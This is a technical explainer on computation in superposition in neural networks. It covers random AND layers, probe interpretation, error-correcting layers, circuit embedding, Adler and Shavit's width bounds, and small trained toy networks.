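A wide random layer contains all four kinds of neurons for every pair of features, in roughly equal numbers. A readout for another pair groups the same neurons differently. Hänni and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution, but the signs of those weights serve the same purpose.

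Other active features add an amount z to each neuron's input. If at most one of A and B is on, the contributions to the readout cancel on average, whatever z is. If both are on, a positive remainder is left because the ReLU bends at 0. With weights of 1 and −1, this remainder is 1 − |z|/2 when |z| is at most 2. For larger |z|, the bend no longer matters and the remainder is 0, so a neuron that other features have pushed far from 0 contributes nothing to the AND.

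The strength of the signal therefore depends on how many other features are on. In this example, one additional active feature makes z either 1 or −1 and lowers the readout from 1 to 0.5. So the theorem assumes that all input vectors have about the same length, which holds when the same number of features is always on. Otherwise, Hänni and colleagues first add two layers that equalize the lengths. Under these conditions, the error is about 1/√d for fixed k, apart from logarithmic factors. The inputs may be in superposition, and their number may be any fixed power of d.

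### Readable but unused

This result changes what one can conclude from a probe, a readout that researchers fit to a network's activations using labelled examples. Suppose a probe on a language model accurately detects "the text asks for a capital and mentions Texas". This does not show that the model computed the AND as a step towards its answer. A random layer that receives the two facts also makes their AND readable, as well as the AND of "mentions Texas" and "contains a semicolon", and the later layers need not use either.

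Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain a finding by Marks (2024). *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* gives some evidence that probes can read the exclusive or of arbitrary pairs of features in language models. This was puzzling because a network that represents two features along separate directions does not automatically represent their exclusive or along a third. It also seems wasteful to compute so many. The number of exclusive ors over subsets of the features grows exponentially with the number of features, so no model could set aside capacity for all of them. One explanation Marks considered is that models represent them as a side effect of some other computation. Random layers show how this could happen, since the exclusive or of two features is a weighted sum of the features and their AND.

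The theorem does not prove that this is the right explanation for language models. Its readout uses the exact signs of the weights, but a probe has to learn a direction from a limited number of examples, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will find one that works. An AND may therefore be readable even when a probe fails. If a probe succeeds, the AND is readable, but not necessarily because of training. A random network serves as a control here too. If a probe does equally well on it, the probe's success is not evidence that the model learned to compute the AND.

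Even if the score is much higher than on the random network, only an intervention can show that later layers use the AND. Hänni and colleagues give the same warning about sparse autoencoders, which may also find some features that play no part in the model's computation. They add that a direction can account for, say, 80 per cent of the variation in a concept without being strong evidence that the model uses it.

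### How exact is the construction?

The construction with random 0/1 weights computes the AND of every pair exactly after thresholding, on every input with at most k features on, provided its conditions hold and ε is below one half. The small example is not exact after thresholding, because three of its five neurons respond to C or D. The layer of 10,000 neurons is exact after thresholding on nearly all inputs.

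The construction is accurate to within any chosen tolerance ε above zero. The required width grows as 1/ε², so reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many neurons. With separate inputs, the readout of A AND B is exactly 1 when A and B are the only active features. Other active features can raise the readout above 1, and no finite width in the theorem removes this error on every input.

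Intervening on one AND also affects the others. In the layer of 10,000 neurons, when A, B and C are on, the readout for each of the three pairs averages 1.1. Suppose we set the outputs of the roughly 100 neurons that read both A and B to 0, their value on an empty input. The readout of A AND B drops to 0, as it should. But about ten of those neurons also read C, so the readouts of A AND C and of B AND C fall from 1.1 to 0.9. In a diagram with a separate gate for each pair, those two readouts would stay at 1.1.

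After thresholding, the diagram and the layer still agree. This is a better result than for the neuron n, where a single swap turned a false AND into a true one. However, intervening on many ANDs at once can make these small shifts add up, and the theorem gives no bound for that case because it covers only the activations that permitted inputs produce.

The diagram for a single AND mainly leaves out weights. Each neuron that reads A and B also reads about 100 other features, with weights as large as the two in the diagram. Setting these extra weights to zero would remove all interference from the readout of A AND B, but it would also change other readouts. For example, with only A and C on, the readout of A AND C would fall from 1 to about 0.9. A complete description of the layer needs ten million entries to list which of the 1,000 features each of the 10,000 neurons reads.

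We can understand why the layer works without that list. Most neurons that read both A and B don't read any of the few other features that are on, so their average is close to the right answer. This explanation is short and holds for nearly every random choice of the weights. But it concerns proportions among many neurons, which a graph of discrete gates cannot represent.

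## Several steps in a row: how errors grow and are corrected

In a chain of reasoning, the result of one step is an input to the next. The second gate of the "Austin" circuit combines t, the result of the first gate, with the fact that the text stops where the answer belongs. So far, a researcher could round t before using it, but the next layer receives the unrounded value.

Suppose t and c each read between 0 and 0.4 when they are off and between 0.6 and 1 when they are on. A cut-off at 0.5 correctly separates on from off for both. The usual AND neuron computes ReLU(t + c − 1). If both are on and read 0.6, the output is 0.2. If t is on and reads 1, while c is off and reads 0.4, the output is 0.4. The output is higher when the AND is false than when it is true, so no cut-off on the output can separate the two cases.

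Smaller errors don't cause this problem. If each readout is within ε of 0 or 1, a true AND gives at least 1 − 2ε and a false one at most 2ε, so a cut-off can separate them whenever ε is below a quarter. But each step can double the error. If the initial inputs each have an error of 0.01, the error can reach 0.32 after five steps and 0.64 after six.

Hänni and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways a layer can represent a feature. A feature is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the activations is always higher when the feature is on than when it is off. It is readable within ε if some weighted sum is always within ε of 1 when the feature is on and within ε of 0 when it is off. Their example uses two numbers x and y between −1 and 1, with the features "x is positive" and "y is positive". Both features are linearly separable, but x = 0.001 and x = −0.001 give nearly the same activations.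 A ReLU layer turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs, so no readout from it, however wide the layer is, can be close to 1 whenever both numbers are positive and close to 0 otherwise.

They also claim that in this example no layer can make the AND even separable. That is too strong, because four neurons can compute the smaller of the two numbers:

min(x, y) = ½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

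This is positive exactly when both numbers are positive. The AND is then separable, but there is no gap between its on and off values, so the slightest interference can flip the result.

The same formula also keeps errors from doubling. The AND of two on/off features is the smaller of their values, and its error is never larger than the larger of the two input errors. But the formula doesn't reduce errors, and when gates share neurons, every layer adds new interference, so a long chain needs a step that removes it.

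### Rounding inside the network

An ordinary ReLU with a negative bias can remove noise from features that are off, but not from features that are on. Two ReLUs together can clean up both:

R(x) = 3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3).

This function is 0 for every x up to 1/3 and 1 for every x from 2/3 upwards, and it rises in a straight line between them. An input of 0.2 becomes 0, an input of 0.9 becomes 1, and an input of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

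Rounding every feature separately would take two neurons per feature, which defeats the purpose of superposition. Hänni and colleagues round sums of features instead:

1. They connect each feature to a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, and give each connection a random sign, +1 or −1.
2. Each neuron adds up the readouts of its features with those signs. If the readouts were exact, the total would be a whole number, and usually 0, since few features are on.
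3. A staircase made of several copies of R rounds the total to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. This takes eight ReLUs per neuron, a constant factor that the theory ignores.

The result is a new encoding of the same features, in which each feature's direction is its pattern of plus and minus ones. If every total was within 1/3 of the correct whole number, and every correct total was within the staircase's range, the new activations are exactly what perfect readouts would have produced. The new directions also overlap, so a readout from the new encoding still has interference of about √(k/d), ignoring logarithmic factors, or 0.02 for five active features and 10,000 neurons.

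The number of features is limited because errors also add up inside each neuron's total. For small k, the noise is about √(m/d^1.5), as in an AND layer with inputs in superposition, and here it must stay below 1/3. With 10,000 neurons and 40,000 features, each neuron adds 400 readouts with errors of 0.01, so the noise is typically 0.2. If the noise follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 1/3 in about one neuron in ten, even though 40,000 is only a twenty-fifth of d^1.5, which is a million. The theorem avoids this problem by keeping m smaller than d^1.5 by a factor of some power of the logarithm.

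To emulate a Boolean circuit with L layers, Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers, which gives a network of depth 2L. Each AND layer computes only the gates that the circuit contains, about m rather than all m²/2 pairs. The required width is about m^(2/3)k², so for fixed k a network of width d can emulate circuits of width about d^1.5. With a million gates per layer and ten active values, however, the factor k² raises the required width from 10,000 to a million neurons, as many as there are gates, before any constants or logarithms. At most k values can be active in each intermediate layer of the circuit, as well as in its input.

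The paper proves in detail that the correction layer works, but only sketches the proof for deep circuits. In the sketch, each network layer approximates one circuit layer and is followed by a correction layer, which keeps the error from growing exponentially. The theorem also excludes a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs (one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/m). It doesn't specify which inputs are excluded, so they could include many of the few on which a rare conclusion holds.

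The exponent 1.5 is specific to this design. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) traces it to how much error the correction layer can provably tolerate. Hänni and colleagues expect that networks can store and compute with around d² features, which they give as the information-theoretic limit. Whether trained networks correct errors at all is an empirical question. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports perturbation tests that address it.

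### Many small networks in one

A step in a real network may be more complicated than a logic gate. *Comp-in-Sup*, a series of research posts on computation in superposition, extends the theory to small networks that can compute anything. One large network with d neurons per layer contains T of these small networks, called circuits in the posts. Each circuit has w neurons per layer and as many layers as the large network. Together the circuits have more neurons than the large network, but at most z circuits are active on any input.

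The researchers published a first version of this idea in 2024 as a sketch. They estimated the interference in a single layer correctly but were wrong about how errors pass from layer to layer. In that design, the noise grows too fast for a deep network. A corrected construction followed in June 2025.

A large network with d = 10,000 has room for 1,000 circuits with w = 10 if each circuit has its own neurons. Suppose instead that the network contains T = 4,000 circuits, with z = 5 active at once.

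The construction splits each layer into ten blocks of 1,000 neurons, one for each position in a circuit. It copies each circuit neuron onto several network neurons, say six, in the matching block, and each network neuron serves 24 circuits on average. A readout averages the six copies. No two circuits share more than one neuron in a block, and the construction reshuffles the copies at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep sharing neurons. The network's weights are the sum of all the circuits' weights, each placed between the corresponding copies.

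Two assumptions about the circuits are essential. An inactive circuit has all its activations at 0, and a small amount of noise in one layer must not switch it on in the next. The post then divides the error into three terms:

- The embedding overlap error is the signal that active circuits spill into other circuits through shared neurons.
- The propagation error is what the next layer makes of errors from the layer before.
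- The ReLU activation error arises when interference switches a neuron on or off that would have done the opposite without it.

The ReLU activation error is negligible because the estimates of the other two errors already account for it. The overlap error depends only on the active circuits. For an inactive circuit, it is typically √(zw/d), which is 0.07 in the example, compared with activations of size 1 in an active circuit.

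The propagation error is different, because it depends on all T circuits. Suppose circuit A is active and circuit B is not. They share a neuron, so B's readout is slightly above 0. In the next layer, B's weights act on this small value and write the result to B's neurons. One of those neurons may now also belong to circuit C, which is active. C thus receives noise from a circuit that has nothing to do with the input. B's activations should be 0 when it is off, but its weights are part of the network on every input. The noise from all the inactive circuits adds up to

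√(Tw/d) × √(zw/d) = √(zTw²/d²).

In the example this is 2 × 0.07, or about 0.14.

If this noise could enter every neuron, all errors would double in each layer. The flat part of the ReLU prevents this by keeping neurons that serve only inactive circuits at 0, as long as the noise is too small to switch them on. Neurons that serve an active circuit must let its signal through, which also lets noise through, so each circuit can use only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers tentatively expect the same limit to hold in trained networks that compute in superposition over several layers.

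The propagation error first appears in layer 2. There are no errors in the input, and the construction can place it directly on the right neurons with the first set of circuit weights already applied. Layer 1 therefore has only overlap errors, and these are what layer 2 passes on. The leading terms for the example, without their constants, are:

| Layer | Error in an inactive circuit | Error in an active circuit |
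|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

Errors build up in the active circuits, in proportion to √(l − 1) at layer l, but not in the inactive ones. An experiment on a network with a single computing layer can't show how networks handle propagation error, because no such error occurs in that network.

### Average and worst cases

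An average error of 0.14 says little about the unluckiest circuit on the unluckiest input. For that, the post gives the term

√(z² log(T) Tw²/d²),

which is about 0.91 in the example, nearly as large as the signal. It comes from treating the error of each active circuit on each possible input as a separate draw from a normal distribution. Five active circuits out of 4,000 can be chosen in so many ways that there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ draws, and the largest should be nearly nine standard deviations from 0. That puts the worst error at 1.24, since the simplified term drops a factor of √2. The researchers acknowledge that the draws aren't fully independent. Even so, at these sizes a typical circuit should work in the early layers, while some circuits probably fail on some inputs.

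Overlap alone can also cause a large error. If an inactive circuit averages six copies and shares a neuron with each of the five active circuits, its error can reach 5/6. More copies would reduce this error, but they make it harder to keep any two circuits from sharing more than one neuron.

The gap between average and worst-case error can be far wider. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a layer can have an expected share of errors below 10⁻²¹ and still get at least one output wrong on most inputs. This example requires more than 10²⁰ outputs, but a smaller version of the effect occurs in any layer with many gates.

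The worst-case term also limits how many circuits fit. Ignoring logarithms, the limit on T is about d²/(z²w²). In the example, this is 40,000, or about 4,700 with the logarithm included. If only the average error had to stay below 1 in layer 2, the limit would be 200,000.

Both limits grow with the square of the network's width, whereas the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially. A layer of a circuit has w² weights and a layer of the network has d². Because the network has only its weights to specify every circuit, the circuits' weights together can't outnumber the network's. The 2024 sketch had already reached this conclusion, and the correction didn't change it.

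The argument is about independent circuits, but a network that stores "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" could use some of the same neurons for both, since the answer is the same. The researchers speculate that this sharing is a reason language models can memorize so much.

### A hand-coded test

In December 2025, the series reported a test of the construction with weights set by hand. Each small circuit holds a two-dimensional vector and an on-indicator, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if not. An active circuit rotates its vector by its own fixed angle at every layer, and an inactive one outputs 0. Each circuit needs four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two for the indicator. The researchers embedded 557 such circuits in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, which could hold only 250 if the circuits didn't share neurons.

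They considered a rotation useless once its error reached 1, the error of always guessing the average vector. With one circuit active, the average error stayed below this baseline for the first four of five rotations. With up to three active, it did so for the first three. The worst cases were much worse:

| Active circuits | Rotations for which every circuit beat the baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | the first two |
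| 2 | the first |
| 3 | none |

The theory predicted much smaller errors for the later layers. For one active circuit, its formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, but the measured error there was no longer below the baseline. The formula assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off, which did happen in the test. These neurons let in more noise, which switched on further neurons. The researchers call this a seizure, and they think it starts in the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

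The earlier theory had also left out several things that the circuits need:

- A plain rotation does not remove noise. It turns a small error into an equally small error in another direction, so an inactive circuit would not stay at 0. That is why the researchers added the indicator.
- The theory assumed that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. All 557 circuits compute their indicators in the same way, so their interference would add up systematically. The researchers had to add balancing weights to cancel it.
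- An active circuit must not amplify its own errors from one layer to the next. The theory had relied on this without listing it as an assumption.
- The circuits have biases, which the original construction did not include.

The researchers say that the method works when T(w/d)² is below about 0.004. For a network of 1,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, this allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. The larger example, with 10,000 neurons and 4,000 circuits, is right at the threshold and would hold four times as many circuits as would fit without sharing. If the threshold carries over to other circuits, sharing only helps in wide networks.

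A different design avoids errors altogether when only one circuit is active. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) uses it to fit (d/w)² circuits into a somewhat wider network with two extra layers, though the construction doesn't directly extend to several active circuits. For logic gates, there are also exact layers that a network can chain.

### Discrete between layers, continuous within them

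A correction layer does inside the network what the researcher's threshold did in the earlier examples. If it rounds every total correctly, the activations that leave it depend only on which features are on, whatever the errors were before. A list of the features that are on completely describes the network's state at that point. In the "Austin" circuit, t can be exactly on or off when the second step begins, although any single readout of it still shows some interference.

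Interventions work well at these boundaries too. A researcher can switch a feature on by adding its direction to the activations. This puts the network in exactly the state it would have reached with the feature on, unless too many active features share a neuron. The later layers then follow the Boolean circuit from that state, as long as it is still sparse and isn't one of the theorem's exceptions. The added direction can be slightly wrong if the next correction layer can remove the error.

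Between two correction layers, the description is only approximate. The AND layer produces values such as 1.1 and 0.2, and changing the neurons of one AND also shifts the values of others. The next correction layer removes these shifts if they are small enough. If they are too large, the correction layer can round a total to the wrong whole number, and the network then continues with a clean encoding of the wrong facts.

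This kind of correction only works for quantities with a few allowed values. In the rotation circuits, the network can restore the indicator to 0 or 1, but it cannot determine which of two nearly equal vectors is right. The researchers note that correcting the vectors would require restricting them to a fixed set of angles. Without that restriction, a discrete description can specify exactly which circuits are running while the vectors they compute drift further from the right values with each layer.

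Even with correction, the diagram doesn't describe everything in the network's weights. Connections between unrelated features remain and still affect the values inside the layers. The diagram can leave them out at the layer boundaries because the network has rounded their effects away.

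## How many exact answers a layer can give

A correction layer removes interference by rounding, but it can't stop interference from arising in the readouts. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives a lower limit for it. Take m features in d dimensions, with m larger than d, and scale every readout so that it gives 1 when only its own feature is on. Then write down how much each feature contributes to each readout, in a table with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, and the rest are interference. All the readouts use the same d activations, so the table has rank at most d. In any such table, the squared sum of the diagonal is at most d times the sum of all squared entries, so the squares add up to at least m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and averaging over the other m(m − 1) entries gives

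average squared interference ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

For three features in a plane, this lower limit is 1/4, which corresponds to an interference of one half. Three directions 120 degrees apart have exactly that much interference. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, the lower limit on interference is about 0.01 per pair of features. So when features outnumber dimensions, their unrounded readouts cannot all be free of interference.

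Outputs can still be exact after thresholding if the interference is small enough, but keeping it that small limits how many exact outputs a layer can give.

### Routing inputs by how many outputs they affect

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, describe a network that computes any chosen list of pairwise ANDs without error. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition. In the basic version at most two input features are on at once. If m′ is the number of outputs, the required width is

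d = √m′ × log m′,

up to a constant factor. For a million outputs, this is about 20,000 neurons if the logarithm has base 2 and the constant is 1.

At these sizes, about 20 randomly chosen neurons encode each feature, and they are 1 when the feature is on. The network computes "the text asks for a capital and mentions Texas" as follows:

1. The output has a channel, a random set of about 20 neurons.
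2. The first weight matrix averages over the neurons that encode each input feature and sends the result to the channel.
3. Each neuron in the channel adds up what it receives and computes the AND with a bias of −1.
4. The second weight matrix averages over the channel and writes the result to a new random set of neurons, which encodes the output.
5. Two more ReLU layers round every neuron to 0 or 1.

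Steps 2 and 4 each combine reading and writing in a single d × d matrix, so the network doesn't need a separate neuron for each feature.

With a million outputs, each neuron belongs to about 1,000 channels. Interference between the channels depends on the influence of the input features, which is the number of outputs each one affects. A feature that affects 32 outputs sends its value to about 640 neurons. Two such features with no output in common still share about 20 neurons by chance, few enough for the interference to average out. Two features that each affect 1,000 outputs, as "the text is in English" might, would each reach about 63 per cent of the neurons and share about 40 per cent. A large part of the layer would then respond as if the ANDs it computes were true.

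Adler and Shavit therefore call a feature light if it affects at most the fourth root of m′ outputs (about 32 here) and heavy if it affects more. An AND of two light features gets its own channel. For two heavy features, the network instead gives each feature a random set of neurons, regardless of which outputs it affects, and the readout uses the neurons they share. This is the idea behind the universal AND construction. It produces more background activity, but few features can be heavy. A million ANDs have two million inputs, so at most about 63,000 features can affect more than 32 outputs each.

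If one feature is heavy and the other light, the network routes the light feature to neurons in the heavy feature's set. This fails for features that affect more than √m′ outputs, or 1,000 here. Adler and Shavit give these features their own input neurons and add a neuron that detects when two of them are on. That neuron uses a large negative weight to switch off every output that combines a heavy and a light feature. It computes none of the ANDs on the list, so nobody would draw it in a circuit for one of them, but without it many of the outputs it switches off would be wrong.

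### Exact at any depth, for few active features

The rounding step works if every neuron that should be 0 is at most 1/4 and every neuron that should be 1 is at least 3/4. A random choice of channels may fail this test for some inputs. Adler and Shavit check every pair of features while building the network, and draw new channels if any pair fails. The finished network is correct on every permitted input, whereas Hänni and colleagues' theorem for deep circuits leaves out a negligible fraction of inputs. Each block of layers passes on a clean encoding, so a network can have any number of blocks without accumulating error.

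A network of width d can compute about d²/(log d)² outputs this way, compared with about d^1.5 for the earlier design. The constant factor matters at realistic sizes. By a rough estimate for a million outputs, the average interference in a channel neuron would be about four times the signal with 20,000 neurons, and about a tenth of the signal with 120,000. Keeping interference small in every neuron for every pair of features takes still more neurons.

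The limit of two active features is restrictive because at most one AND can then be true, which leaves the next layer nothing to combine it with. The "Austin" circuit needs three active features. To handle three, Adler and Shavit make many pairs of copies of the network and randomly assign each feature to one copy in each pair. With enough pairs, any two of the active features appear together in some copy without the third. A copy that receives all three switches off, and the network adds up the results of the others.

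For k active features, this multiplies the width by about k × 2ᵏ × log m. With k = 3 and a million features, the factor is about 480. The formula then gives 9.6 million neurons for a million outputs, more than one neuron per output. If the constants are 1, the design starts to save neurons only at about 400 million outputs. Adler and Shavit acknowledge the exponential growth with k as a limitation.

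### Counting tasks

Adler and Shavit also prove a lower bound, which shows that no other design can need much less width. Suppose a fixed architecture has weights that take B bits to specify. These bits have 2ᴮ possible settings, so the architecture can carry out at most 2ᴮ different tasks. Computing the same m′ ANDs with the outputs in a different order counts as a different task, because some output positions then hold different ANDs. There are m′! orders, so for the architecture to handle all of them, B must be at least log₂(m′!), which is roughly m′ log₂ m′. Three ANDs, for example, have six orders, so two bits are too few because they have only four settings. A million ANDs require about 18.5 million bits.

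A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, m′ log m′ can therefore be at most some multiple of d², and the number of outputs at most about

d² / log d.

Shi and colleagues note that this form of the bound depends on a fixed number of layers and fixed weight precision, since more layers or more precise weights can specify more tasks at the same width. The count of bits holds without this condition, for any activation function and any pattern of connections.

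The estimated number of features a layer can store is far larger than the number of outputs it can compute. By a standard estimate for random directions, 10,000 dimensions have room for about 7 × 10¹⁰ directions that overlap by less than 0.1, and 20,000 dimensions have room for about 5 × 10²¹. For a single layer with 16-bit weights, the counting argument allows at most about 65 million computed outputs at the smaller width and 240 million at the larger. Doubling the width therefore squares the storage estimate but only about quadruples the limit on computed outputs. Part of the difference is that the storage estimate leaves out the weights needed to write and read the features.

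Allowing some errors does not change the bound much. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, where ε is below one half, two tasks that differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs still need different weights, because one network can't stay within the error limit on both. Adler and Shavit show that enough such tasks remain to require some multiple of m′ log m′ bits. They measure the error on m′ inputs, each of which turns on the two features of one AND. If the error were measured on all inputs with two active features, a network that always outputs 0 could pass when the list of ANDs is short.

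The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, because the tasks then differ only in which pairs are on the list. Choosing 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs of a thousand features takes about 10 bits per AND. Choosing all of them takes no bits, because there is only one way to do it. The bound therefore doesn't contradict the universal AND construction, whose width grows only as a power of log m. Computing the AND of every pair in a fixed order is a single task, and the weights that pick out individual pairs are in the readouts, outside the layer.

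### What the bound means for explanations

The same counting argument limits how short an explanation can be. If an explanation of a network is exact and complete about its outputs, a reader can work out every output from it, so different tasks need different explanations. For almost every task, the explanation must have at least as many bits as the counting argument gives.

A circuit diagram is already close to this minimum. Naming one of a million features takes about 20 bits, so listing a million ANDs of two features each takes about 40 million bits. There are about 2 to the power of 38.9 million possible ordered lists, so for most of them no notation could be much shorter than the diagram. If a network's capacity were full of such arbitrary associations, its weights would also be about this long, and no exact account of all the associations could be much shorter. Adler and Shavit's network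 is not quite full. It has about log m′ times the minimum number of parameters, or 20 times for a million outputs, so the diagram can be shorter than the weights by about that factor, though it still has a million entries.

An explanation of everything this network computes can therefore be discrete and exact after thresholding, but it usually can't be short. A single AND is easy to explain by naming its two features and the neurons in its channel. This explanation correctly predicts the rounded output on every permitted input.

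The bound also does not apply to any one task. For example, the single line "output i is the AND of features i and i + 1" can describe a million ANDs. A language model probably contains both arbitrary and regular structure. The pairing of states with capitals is largely arbitrary, so an exact account has to list the pairs. The procedure for looking up a capital could be the same for every state, in which case it needs to be described only once.

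Adler and Shavit note that their bound concerns what an architecture can express before training, not a single trained model. They sketch a possible extension to language models trained on different shufflings of a text of r words. If every two sufficiently different orders led to models that compute different functions, most of those models would need about r log r bits to describe. They don't prove that this condition holds. Even if it does, the result would apply to models trained on most shuffled texts, and a model trained on ordinary text may be an exception with a much shorter description.

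### Few errors on average, or none at all

A network might need less width if it only had to be right on nearly all permitted inputs instead of every one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate the width needed for several versions of this weaker requirement in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, previously called *The Ball and the Box*. In their model, a vector of width d stores m features along random directions, and k randomly chosen features are on. Each pair of features has its own readout with a cut-off. The limit of d²/log d does not apply to this model because it doesn't count the neurons or weights of these separate readouts.

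The readout for a pair is the sum of the readouts of its two features. It is near 2 if both are on, near 1 if one is, and near 0 if neither is, so a natural cut-off is 1.5. The interference in each feature's readout is about √(k/d) times a draw from a standard normal distribution. For large N, the largest of N such draws is about √(2 ln N). λ₁ is this value for the k active features, and λ₀ is this value for the m − k inactive ones. With a million features and ten active, λ₁ is 2.15 and λ₀ is 5.26.

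The pairs most likely to cause errors are the ten million with one feature on and one off. They give a false alarm if their interference exceeds 0.5. The required width depends on what the network has to achieve:

- For no errors at all on most inputs, the worst pair must stay below the cut-off. It combines the highest active readout with the highest inactive one, so its interference is 2.15 + 5.26 = 7.40, in units of √(k/d). This requires k × (7.40/0.5)², or about 2,190 dimensions.
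- For the expected number of errors to be close to zero, only each pair's own error probability matters, so the calculation can treat the ten million pairs as separate draws. The largest is then about 8.03, which requires about 2,580 dimensions.

Raising the cut-off from 1.5 to about 1.63 reduces the required width, because false alarms are a greater risk than misses. The two lowest active readouts together fall short by only about 2 × 2.15 = 4.29. The higher cut-off gives both kinds of error the same safety margin, and the required width becomes k × (7.40 + 4.29)² for no errors and k × (8.03 + 4.29)² for few expected errors.

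| Cut-off | Expected number of errors near 0 | No errors on most inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) ≈ 2,580 | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² ≈ 2,190 |
| Best choice | 2k(√2 λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² ≈ 1,520 | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² ≈ 1,370 |

These four widths are only illustrative, because the formulas become accurate when k is large and here k is 10. The largest of ten normal draws is typically about 1.5, not the 2.15 that the formulas assume. With the finite-size correction that Li and colleagues use, the two widths for no errors fall to about 1,460 and 740. Even the corrected widths mark only the middle of a gradual transition. In simulations with 1,024 active features and the higher cut-off, the network got every output right in about 15 per cent of random draws at the corrected width, and in 99.8 per cent at 1.5 times that width.

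In the model, it also helps to round before computing, because the stored vector can be narrower. Recovering every feature with a cut-off and then applying exact ANDs takes k(λ₁ + λ₀)² dimensions, or about 550 by the first-order formula, compared with 1,370 for reading the ANDs directly. But rounding requires a separate unit for each feature, so it uses many more neurons.

### Errors that cluster on rare inputs

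Having no errors on most inputs takes less width than having few errors on average, because many pairs share each feature's readout. If d is 2,000, the typical interference in a readout is about 0.07. On an ordinary input, each active feature reads about 1, and an inactive feature causes a false alarm only if it reads above 0.5, which is about seven standard deviations. The chance that even one of the million features does so is less than one in a million.

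If one active feature reads 1.3, it causes a false alarm with every inactive feature that reads above 0.2, and there are about 2,300 of these. Only a few inputs in ten thousand have an active readout this high, but they raise the average by about half an error per input. A network can therefore be right on most inputs and still have a high expected number of errors.

In an extreme example from Li and colleagues, with 1,024 active features out of 1,024¹⁶, a network of suitable width was completely right in all 4,096 simulated draws. With 1,024⁶⁴ features, a network 1.5 times the corrected width for a cut-off of 1.5 was also completely right in every draw, although the exact expected number of wrong outputs is 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The draws that produce these errors are so rare that a test of this size would almost never include one.

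The earlier example of a layer that fails on most inputs despite a tiny error rate comes from another of their simulations. In it, 1,024 of about 10¹² features are on, the vector has 273,387 dimensions, and the network uses the higher cut-off. The network gets at least one output wrong in 85 per cent of draws, but the expected number of wrong outputs is 427 out of about 6 × 10²³, an error rate of 7 × 10⁻²². The rate is this low because nearly all pairs have both features off, and the network almost never gets those pairs wrong. Li and colleagues prove that this average error rate goes to zero whenever d is large compared with k, however many features there are.

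All these results assume that the active features are chosen at random, independently of their directions. Someone who knows the directions can choose active features that all have a positive overlap with the same readout. Their interference then grows in proportion to k instead of √k, and with a cut-off of 1.5, a layer needs a width of order k² log m instead of k log m to be right on every input. Features with related meanings also occur together in real text, and if their directions are similar, the interference on ordinary inputs could be larger than the random model predicts.

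## What small trained networks learn

The designs in the last three sections show what a network can do if someone picks its weights by hand. Training only adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of error, and may produce something different from any of these designs.

### One neuron cancels another

Elhage and colleagues trained the earliest example, a network that computes absolute values. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so each feature needs two neurons if features don't share them. Most features were 0 on any input, and the others took random values between −1 and 1. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used two neurons per feature.

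Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, which could fit only 20 features without sharing neurons. They weighted each feature in the loss at 80 per cent of the one before it, and varied how often features were active. When features were active 30 per cent of the time, each neuron was used for a single feature. At 10 per cent, a few neurons were used for more than one, and at 0.1 per cent, every neuron was used for many.

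In a network with only a little sharing, Elhage and colleagues could work out how two features used the same neuron. The neuron reads them with unequal weights, for example 2 and −½, and writes to their outputs with the reciprocal weights:

n = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), which adds ½n to output 1 and 2n to output 2.

If only feature 2 is on, at −1, then n is ½. Output 2 receives 1, which is correct, and output 1 receives a small error of 0.25. If only feature 1 is on, at 1, then n is 2. Output 1 receives the correct value of 1, but output 2 receives 4 when it should be 0. Another neuron, which fires when feature 1 is positive, cancels this error by subtracting more than 4 from output 2. If it subtracts 5, for example, the total is −1, and a final ReLU on the outputs turns it into 0.

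The cancellation causes errors when both features are on. With feature 1 at 1 and feature 2 at −1, the shared neuron adds 5 to output 2 and the other neuron subtracts 5, so the output is 0 instead of 1. This rarely happens if features are sparse. But a diagram of how the network computes the absolute value of feature 2 must include two edges from feature 1, even though that value doesn't depend on feature 1. This pattern did not explain a few of the weights, which Elhage and colleagues believed acted as small conditional biases.

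### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, as a test case for parameter decomposition. They called what the network did "compressed computation" because they suspected it might differ subtly from computation in superposition.

The natural baseline is a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. An ignored function causes no error when its feature is negative, because the ReLU is then 0, and an average squared error of 1/3 when it is positive. The error therefore averages 1/6 per ignored function, or 0.0833 over all 100 functions. The trained network had a lower loss than this, and it used combinations of neurons to respond to each feature at about 70 per cent of the correct strength. It therefore seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

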